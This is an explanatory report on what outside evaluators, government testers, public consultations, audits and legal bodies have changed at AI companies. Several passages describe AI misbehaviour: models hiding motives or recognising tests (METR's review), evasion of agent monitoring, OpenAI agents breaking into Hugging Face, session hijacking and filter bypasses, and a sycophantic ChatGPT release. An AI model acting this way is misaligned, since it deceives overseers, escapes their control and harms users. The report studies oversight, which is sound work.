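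### METR's review of a risk report

Evaluators can also check a company's argument that a model is safe. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial report on whether Claude Opus 4 might, on its own initiative, sabotage people's work in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible and asked METR to review the reasoning.

METR got the full text of Anthropic's report, including passages withheld from the public, along with an internal critique, sample test data and written answers to its questions. It also wanted to check some of those answers with employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. Anthropic could review METR's text for confidential information before publication, and made no changes to it.

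In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 couldn't hide its intentions while carrying out a complicated plan. METR replied that hiding a motive might not be complicated, because a model could simply learn not to write it down. It also thought that the model might recognise a safety test without mentioning it, which would make its good behaviour in such tests less reassuring. METR still considered the risk low, mainly because the model wasn't very capable and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

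The review also exposed a factual mistake. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This mattered because a model that is penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 were new, so METR had dropped more than 11 of the original problems, because Anthropic either changed its report or gave METR more evidence.

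This is stronger evidence for the value of outsiders than Apollo's test, because Anthropic did not know about its mistake until METR asked. But the review changed only the report, not the model. Anthropic (2025) described the edits as "clarifying the situation as it existed rather than introducing new safeguards". The edits also came too late to affect the launch, since Claude Opus 4 had been on sale for three months when the official review began in August and for five when METR published the review.

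METR had also recommended putting less pressure on models' written reasoning. Anthropic did so with two newer models, but it isn't clear whether METR's advice was the reason. METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and its methods would not have caught a company determined to mislead it.

In March, METR (2026) published a similar review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again accepted the report's conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer judging the same argument before release would not have had that evidence, and so would have had less reason to accept the conclusion.

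### What government testers got fixed

The clearest cases of outside tests changing a safeguard involve government testers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The American centre found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser for its user. The centre's testers combined these with a way of manipulating the model and could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded by changing its software and retraining some of its filters.

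Both organisations also tested the filters meant to stop people from using Claude to make weapons. Their findings included a general method of getting past the filters. Anthropic redesigned part of the system to remove the underlying weakness instead of just blocking that method.

In these cases, unlike Apollo's, the companies don't claim to have known about the flaws already. They credit the testers and describe what they changed. But the companies wrote these accounts themselves, and they had an interest in appearing cooperative to two governments that might regulate them. The American centre attacked ChatGPT Agent after its release, so its findings improved the product but had no effect on the decision to launch it.

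A company can accept this kind of finding more easily than a warning like Apollo's. If testers can repeatedly break into a user's session, nobody at the company can reasonably deny the flaw, and fixing it costs little and causes no delay. Whether a model is too deceptive to release is a matter of judgement, and accepting the warning could cost the company months of sales. We should therefore expect outside tests to change many more safeguards than release dates, even if evaluators are equally good at finding both kinds of problem.

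A bad test result doesn't always justify a delay. Before Anthropic released an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the two governments' testers found that they could routinely get around its built-in safeguards. The testers didn't advise against the release in their published findings. Anthropic had judged that the model was not capable enough to need its strictest protections, and safeguards matter less when a model can't help much with anything catastrophic.

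### Can an evaluator hold up a launch?

Under the companies' safety frameworks, outsiders can comment on a release but cannot block it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside testing when the company decides a launch warrants it and suitable testers are available. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has committed the company to outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers give their opinion, and Anthropic's executives decide how to respond. The companies adopted these rules themselves and can rewrite them, but they will not be able to rewrite the Illinois requirement for annual audits, which starts in 2028.

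Even a review without binding power can change what a company tells the public. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that the danger from models automating AI research was low. METR wrote two versions of the review, the second covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. But the section covered Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, so the review could again influence only later decisions.

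Cases where a company clearly overrode an outside evaluator are hard to find, partly because confidentiality agreements can prevent evaluators from complaining. In a well-documented case from April 2025, OpenAI overrode some of its own testers, who thought a new version of ChatGPT felt slightly off. The company released it because other tests and a trial with users had gone well, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra also followed the company's own tests.

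Employees may be better placed than outside evaluators to stop a release, because they use the model every day and can raise a problem before anyone sets a launch date. But if an evaluator's private warning led a company to postpone an unannounced launch, the public would probably not hear about it.

### Models already in use inside the company

Tests run shortly before a public launch come too late to affect the company's decision to start using the model internally. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan also suspected the companies' published tests did not always reflect how they had used their models.

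METR has begun to examine companies' internal use of AI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a trial assessment of the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) also placed a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks. The researcher got around the company's monitoring of its AI agents with modest effort, though METR thought current models would find this very hard.

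OpenAI took part in the trial assessment, but in July its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to Gioino, the company had deliberately left safeguards off for that test. An assessment of how a company used its models in March is little help in predicting which safeguards it will leave off in July. To influence such decisions, evaluators would have to be present when the company makes them.

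### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. But in September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing New York Times reporting that the company had dictated the terms of the investigation and supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity.

METR's technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. At the start of October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

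OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

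The researchers gave a different account in a joint letter and in posts on X (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The researchers denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press, and feared the company would use the dismissals to justify ending or restricting METR's work.

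Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate need to protect sensitive information, and employers often have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. The accusations that Korbak and Wang describe are quite different, which fits OpenAI's claim of several separate violations. But OpenAI gave no details that anyone could check, and it dismissed METR's main contact soon after METR published a report on one of the company's worst failures. Korbak could have broken a real rule while doing his job, especially if nobody had made clear how much he could tell METR.

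Whoever is right, the dismissals could make outside evaluation less effective. Evaluators need employees to tell them which data exist and which of the company's answers are incomplete. Employees who aren't sure what they may disclose will probably say less. A written agreement on what evaluators may ask and employees may answer would help, and would also protect the company from employees who disclose too much.

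OpenAI kept working with METR and in November made it one of its four on-site assessors. OpenAI's protocols for the assessors also cover their discussions with employees. METR's selection is evidence against the researchers' fear that it would lose its role altogether, but not against their fear that its access would narrow. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that.

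Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thought that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, but praised its choice of organisations and noted that it had invited them voluntarily. The level of access affects how many flaws the assessors find. If they could also read internal plans as an employee can, they might see what OpenAI intended to release before it received their findings, and whether it changed those plans afterwards.

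## What has consulting the public and affected groups changed?

Most of the people an AI system could harm will never test it or advise its developer. A company can still ask for their views, but few do. Kallina and colleagues asked 130 people who develop AI about one system each had worked on. 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in its development. For people who were affected by the system without using it, the figures were 32% and 11%. Typical users took part in 58% of the projects.

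Respondents most often said the development team decided whom to involve (44%), followed by senior executives and the company's lawyers (35% each). Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics. Their reasons for involving people were mostly commercial, such as making the product easier to use, while 11% wanted to give people affected by the product a say. One interviewee had warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that they cared only about bad publicity. The same person described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want" from the people the company consulted.

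Regulation may bring more outsiders into projects, but any it adds seem to be experts rather than members of the public. In regulated industries, 19% of projects involved no outsiders, compared with 34% elsewhere. This difference is not statistically significant, and with about 60 projects in each group, the true gap could be anything from zero to 30 percentage points. The evidence is stronger for independent risk assessors, who took part in 17% of the regulated projects and 2% of the others. That gap remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons they had made. The public took part in only 3% of the regulated projects and 5% of the rest.

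The survey represents ordinary commercial AI better than the companies with the most capable models. Kallina and colleagues recruited most respondents through a paid research website, and 84% lived in Europe. Most of the systems were for use inside an organisation, where there is often less reason to ask the public. However, Groves and colleagues had found similar problems at commercial AI labs in late 2022. Participation was expensive, staff who tried it worked in isolation from each other, and some worried about exploiting the people they consulted. Staff also found it hard to decide whom to ask about a general-purpose model, because nobody knew where people would use it. Several large companies have since run public consultations despite these problems.

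### What participants learned

In October 2023, Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University held the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI with the Center for New Democratic Processes. Brookings describes it as the first national deliberative event on AI in the United States. Forty randomly selected residents of 21 states met by video over eight days. Eight computer scientists and ethicists explained to them how AI systems work and how developers build them from health records, pictures of faces, search histories and government data.

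Zhang (2024) reports in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that participants saw both benefits and risks in these systems. They were more inclined to blame the organisations that develop and deploy a harmful system than the people who use it. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who was responsible. They also agreed that a system that violates someone's rights does serious harm even when its answer is "technically correct".

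By the end of the assembly, nearly all the participants felt they could explain what AI is and does. This is some evidence against the objection that ordinary people can't follow the subject. But the participants were judging their own understanding, and explaining what AI does is much easier than judging whether a model is safe to release. No company had promised to respond to the assembly, and Zhang addressed most of the recommendations to the government.

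Two years later, Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft helped organise a larger exercise with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which describes it in *People Shaping AI*. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for their users. The participants read briefing papers, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Outside academics and charities had checked the briefing papers for balance.

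Participants liked the idea of agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them in medicine or finance. They became more open to these uses if the agent had safeguards, such as having to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Designers could use these findings because they identify a specific safeguard that would make people more comfortable. But the lab didn't state in its announcement how many participants changed their minds, or by how much.

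The announcement also doesn't mention any product that a company changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the discussions "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which were security, privacy and safeguards. Cohere seems to have taken the discussions as support for its existing plans. The companies may have made changes later without announcing them. The lab planned a second forum for 2026, with more companies.

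### New rules for a model

Anthropic has trained a model on rules that members of the public helped to write. The company normally trains its Claude models on a "constitution", a written set of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to produce an alternative constitution. They recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI.

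Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after voting on 30. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that agreed with it.

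The constitution included statements that scored above about 0.72. A statement that 86% of each group supported would score 0.74 and be included, while one that 98% of one group and 70% of the other supported would score 0.69 and be left out, even though its average support was 84%. The method stops a large group from overruling a small one. But it also leaves out the questions people disagree on most, which may be the ones where a company most needs the public's help.

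Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The public's model was less biased across nine social categories, such as age and religion, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about a contentious topic, it tended to reframe it positively where the other model refused to answer. The public's principles seem to have changed how the model behaved. But Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed those principles, so we can't tell whether it behaved as the participants intended.

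This was a research model, and Anthropic did not replace Claude's constitution with the public's. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle informed by the exercise, that the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. The participants therefore had a small influence on a model that millions of people used.

OpenAI has a similar set of rules, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each participant read between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

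The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may be less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

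OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes, and its staff decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary of the company's post, describes three of the results:

| What participants wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content | Clarified that models may write it for a broad or unspecified audience |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
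| Erotica for consenting adults | Put off a decision until it had done more research |

OpenAI may have been right to refuse tailored political content, in which case following the participants would have made the rules worse. Someone who reads a single persuasive message has no particular reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent a million different ones. It is also unclear how much the consultation contributed to the change OpenAI did make, because its reviewers considered the participants' views alongside changes already under way. The company never asked participants whether its proposals reflected what they had meant.

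### Nobody asked about a release

Participants in these exercises were not asked whether a company should release a particular model. In an earlier pilot that came closer to that question, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with OpenAI in June 2023 to find out which AI risks most worried the American public. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* said the results would inform tests of models and "release criteria".

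*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the Collective Intelligence Project, found that participants wanted regulation and worried about misuse and relying too heavily on technology that people don't understand. They were more concerned about good governance than about any specific risk. The project recommended that developers test models for overreliance, monitor their effects after release and publish data on how people use them. There is no public evidence that the results delayed or stopped a release. Some of the results would have been hard to turn into release criteria. For example, a company can set a limit on how often a model gives dangerous advice, but it can't test a model for whether the industry is well governed.

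The consultation on the Model Spec touched on one later release decision, the adult mode for ChatGPT. Participants supported erotica for adults, and Altman promised it seven weeks after OpenAI had said it would wait for more research. The company's well-being council opposed the plan, so OpenAI had heard opposite advice from two groups of outsiders. A company that receives conflicting advice can follow the group it already agrees with and still truthfully say that it consulted people.

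OpenAI noted, however, that the survey participants had judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot, which were the council's main concerns. The participants could say what adults wanted, but the council knew more about who might get hurt. OpenAI could have told the participants how often its age check failed and asked them again. If most had still supported the release, the company would have had a much stronger claim to public backing. A change of mind would have shown that the original result depended on what OpenAI had left out of the question.

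### How a consultation can absorb criticism

Critics of participation see a more basic problem than leaving out a question. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that public bodies record comments in ways that keep the most serious criticism from affecting the decision. An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it counts meetings and sorts comments into categories chosen in advance. A worry about data security fits these categories easily, but a demand that the agency not use the system at all often doesn't, so it disappears from the record. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and looked for it in 22 documents about three AI systems used by American local governments.

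One of the systems is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Since August 2016, the child welfare department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used it when someone calls a hotline to report that a child may be in danger. The tool uses records the county already holds to score the family's risk, and staff consider the score when they decide whether to investigate.

By the county's own account, it consulted people carefully. In its FAQ, the county calls community engagement "a priority for the County throughout the project" and mentions six meetings about the tool, including three early ones to get feedback from "key external stakeholders". The county also commissioned an outside ethics review and evaluations of the tool's introduction and effects.

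Pandey and Saxena checked who these stakeholders were. An evaluation of the process lists the department's own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions participation by a family that the tool might score. At the community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters said it would use only existing data.

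Researchers who worked with affected families in 2019 recorded a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county considered this objection, even to reject it. The ethics reviewers focused on accuracy and wrote that there were "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". This is a serious argument, since with a less accurate tool the county would miss more children in danger and investigate more innocent families. But it doesn't address the concern of a parent who thinks the county shouldn't score families this way at all.

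These documents may not include everything the county heard. Someone could have raised the objection about poverty at a meeting without it being recorded, or officials could have discussed it and disagreed. The advocacy groups may have spoken for families. Pandey and Saxena did not interview anyone who was there, because they wanted to study the official record. They also do not show that children would have been better off if the county had listened. They do cite a 2022 analysis which found that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, and that staff reduced the gap to 9% by overruling the tool when their own judgement differed. This reduced one of the tool's harms, regardless of what the meetings achieved.

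The evidence from Detroit has a different weakness, because its source for the city council's debate is a radio station's report, not the council's minutes. In September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told the council that police were using racially biased face recognition on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council voted to extend the face recognition contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated her criticism of racism as a mere preference about how to fight crime, but the radio report can't show how the council officially recorded what she said.

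Their theory is also hard to disprove. They describe Oakland, California, where the law gives a citizens' commission a role in approving police surveillance technology, as a partial escape from the trap, and treat the commission's later difficulties as the trap returning. They do say they would be proved wrong by a consultation that held a public body to account for its AI system without any outside legal authority, and they found no such case in the research they reviewed. But they chose three American cases, all with organised opposition, and interpreted the documents themselves without reporting how often their separate readings agreed.

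Companies' consultations have some of the same features. Anthropic's researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so. A statement that Anthropic shouldn't release the model would have been just as useless for training it. OpenAI's participants could rank four answers, but they couldn't use the ranking to say that ChatGPT shouldn't discuss the subject with anyone. Both companies wanted comments they could turn into rules, so they could have designed their exercises this way without bad motives. But the results don't show whether the public would have agreed to a release.

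A consultation that changes little may still be useful, because it can show a company that people mostly agree with its rules. A consultation is harder to defend if it never gave people a chance to object to the main decision, especially since power over the decision seemed to matter in the environmental cases.

### Keeping a record of what each comment changed

A company or public body could make its consultations easier to check by publishing what it did with each contribution. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" for this. Suppose a city uses an AI system to draw plans for new parks, and a wheelchair user at a workshop points out that it keeps drawing entrances with steps. The ledger would record how the city recruited the participants, what they had agreed to and whether it paid them. It would also link the comment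 to the developer's change and to a test comparing drawings from before and after the change.

The city would repeat the test whenever the developer updated the system. If the steps came back, everyone could see that the developer had undone the change. Repeating the test matters for AI because companies often replace their models, and a rule that participants won for one model can disappear from the next without anyone deciding to remove it.

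Mushkani also wants participants to receive continuing credit or payment for as long as their tests remain useful. Authorised community representatives could restrict or pause some of the system's functions, but only if the organisation had agreed to give them this power.

Mushkani based the ledger's design on documents from four urban planning projects, one of which held a workshop where 29 people wrote 440 prompts for an image generator. The projects mostly described participation in ordinary prose, which made it hard to trace a comment to a particular change. Mushkani has checked that the ledger's data format works but has not tested the ledger on a system in use, so we don't know whether it would lead developers to act on more comments or only add to their paperwork.

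Pandey and Saxena doubt that better records are enough. They expect a more detailed record to leave out the same objections if the agency still chooses the categories in advance. They want agencies to publish dissenting testimony and demands not to use a system. A ledger could meet part of their criticism by including the comments an agency rejected and its reasons. Without these, any consultation would look successful, because the ledger would list only comments that led to a change.

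AI companies have already published some of what such a record would need. Huang and colleagues released the anonymised votes and the code they used to choose the principles, so anyone can check how the public's statements became a constitution. OpenAI released its participants' responses and explained why it rejected some of their preferences. But neither release includes the company's plans from before the consultation, so readers can't tell what the company would have done anyway.

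Repeatable tests also suit some comments much better than others. A developer can test whether a model still draws steps or gives biased answers, but it can't write a test for an objection to releasing the model. The ledger would have to record that objection, and the developer's answer, in words.

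## Do outsiders achieve more when they hold legal power or can publish?

A company that runs a consultation decides what people can object to, but some outsiders can act without being consulted. A researcher can buy access to a product, test it and publish the results. A state attorney general can go to court to stop a company from reorganising. Outsiders like these have changed products and company rules, though they have rarely stopped a release.

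### Naming the companies

In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. All three products made very few mistakes with lighter-skinned men but many with darker-skinned women. The researchers shared the results privately with the companies in December 2017 and gave them seven weeks to respond before naming them in public.

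Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reran the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The table gives error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
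| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about six months. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates.

This audit is closer to a test of influence than the cases of OpenAI's adult mode or Axon's drones. The researchers measured the same products on the same photographs before and after the audit, and compared them with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named. If the whole industry had been improving anyway, those two companies should have improved too. Amazon is as large as the named companies, so it could have afforded to make the same improvements.

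But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their error rates may have been even higher then. Their 2018 rates were within the range of the named companies' 2017 rates, as we would expect if Amazon and Kairos had changed little, but that doesn't prove it. The comparison also covers only five companies, and Buolamwini had an interest in finding that her first audit had worked.

The second test also corrected IBM's own figures. The company had built a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate the researchers found. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

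The products improved for the people they had served worst, but the fixes had drawbacks and limits. IBM built a new collection of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to this use. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition programs on a related task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

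### What happened to such audits

The audit changed how well the products worked, but companies took longer to change whom they sold them to. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. Campaigners had cited Gender Shades for two years by then, so it probably helped, but the timing suggests the protests mattered more. In 2022 Microsoft announced it would retire the feature that guessed people's sex.

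Large language models are harder to audit this way. Face analysis software gives one of two answers, so a researcher can count the wrong ones. A chatbot can answer almost any question in many different ways, and its developer may replace it before the researcher publishes. Companies' terms of use may also forbid the probing that finds dangerous behaviour. In 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith.

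Researchers who test a public product also do so too late to influence its launch, and they can't test a model that a company uses only internally. If they find a way to get a model's help with a biological weapon, they can't safely publish the details. Many of the worst risks from AI are hard to count and unsafe to describe, so publication works less well for them.

Bad publicity can also make companies more secretive. One practitioner whom Wang and colleagues interviewed worked at a company too afraid of criticism to do any responsible AI work that the public could see. Good publicity seemed to motivate companies much less, though one had tried to live up to an ethics award.

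### The trust that appoints Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has given some legal power to people outside the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, although Anthropic's board chose the first five.

The trust holds a special class of shares that pay nothing but let it elect and remove directors. At first it could elect one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and it can now elect four of seven. The founders hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That share lets them choose the other three directors.

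The trust can therefore influence a release only indirectly. The trustees choose most of the directors, the directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive's staff assess the model. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it didn't expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions. It wanted the trust to make sure the company's leaders had good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, instead of trying to be first to market.

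KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that two of the directors the trust appointed, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, sit on the board's safety and risk committee. But the board may not have to approve a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for managers to leave such a decision to the directors.

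The public can't tell how much power the trust has, because Anthropic hasn't published the trust agreement. In 2023 the company said the trust had a right to advance notice of certain major actions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could also block important decisions. It isn't publicly known whether those decisions include releasing a model.

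Shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic says it included this option because the arrangement is an experiment and might go wrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that the company has never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, October 2026) found nothing in the company's charter that lets shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the rule must be in the unpublished agreement. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus later that month, thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust offers some protection against outside investors who want a faster release, but much less against founders who want one and have employees' support.

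The trust had also left one of its four board seats vacant when loops wrote, so there were three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust itself had a vacancy too. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees who might later want a job at the company have a reason not to annoy its managers, though there is no evidence that Cuéllar was lenient.

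### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plans

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in December 2024 it announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have held shares and run charitable programmes, but it would no longer have controlled the company. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could challenge the plan in court because they supervise charities in their states.

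Civil society groups, former employees and several well-known AI researchers urged the two attorneys general to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

This is some of the best evidence of outside influence on an AI company, because OpenAI had published its original plan before the outsiders intervened, so we can compare the plan with the result. That is rarely possible with a release decision. It is harder to tell how much each group contributed. The campaigners had no power to block the plan, and the attorneys general might have objected without them. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, was also suing to stop the change. The campaigners probably made it easier for the attorneys general to be firm, but the attorneys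 general's ability to go to court gave OpenAI a reason to negotiate.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 on terms agreed with both states. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned on the issue, counts 20 concessions. It considers the most important to be a rule that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide about safety and security. In the Panalba exercise, a change in the board's stated duty accounted for most of the difference in its decisions, so this rule could matter a great deal if the directors take it seriously.

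The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also provides that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role."

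But the committee already had a similar power. In February 2025, eight months before the deal, OpenAI (2025) told governments that the committee could delay a release until it had resolved any safety concerns. OpenAI's board could have removed that power at any time until the attorneys general turned it into a commitment to the state. They also made the committee more independent. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the committee's chair and at least one other director of the nonprofit must stay off the company's board, and that OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

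The other directors may sit on both boards, and many do. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", but she still thought the terms were much stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals.

### Has anyone used these powers?

No public evidence shows that Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee has stopped or delayed a release. Anthropic's management announced the restrictions on Mythos Preview and the six-week delay to pretraining. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as OpenAI's own choice. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough, and the committee can step in afterwards.

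OpenAI's managers may have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because they expected the committee to object. Outsiders can't tell, because, as Aprill points out, companies like OpenAI don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves. The committee could help by publishing how often it has asked for changes or threatened to halt a release, even if it kept the details private.

Anthropic's trust also didn't prevent the company from weakening its rules. The October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic hasn't published the trustees' advice, so they may have agreed with the change or objected and been overruled.

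### What the new laws give outsiders

Several governments now regulate companies that build the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises three state laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits. Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

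| Rules | Information | Outside tests | Permission needed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days | Not required, but companies must say how far they used outside evaluators | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | Not required | No |
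| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Independent audit every year from 2028 | No |
| EU code of practice (since August 2025) | Reports on each of the riskiest models to the EU's AI Office | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | No |

Outsiders mostly gain information from these laws. A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further by forbidding companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

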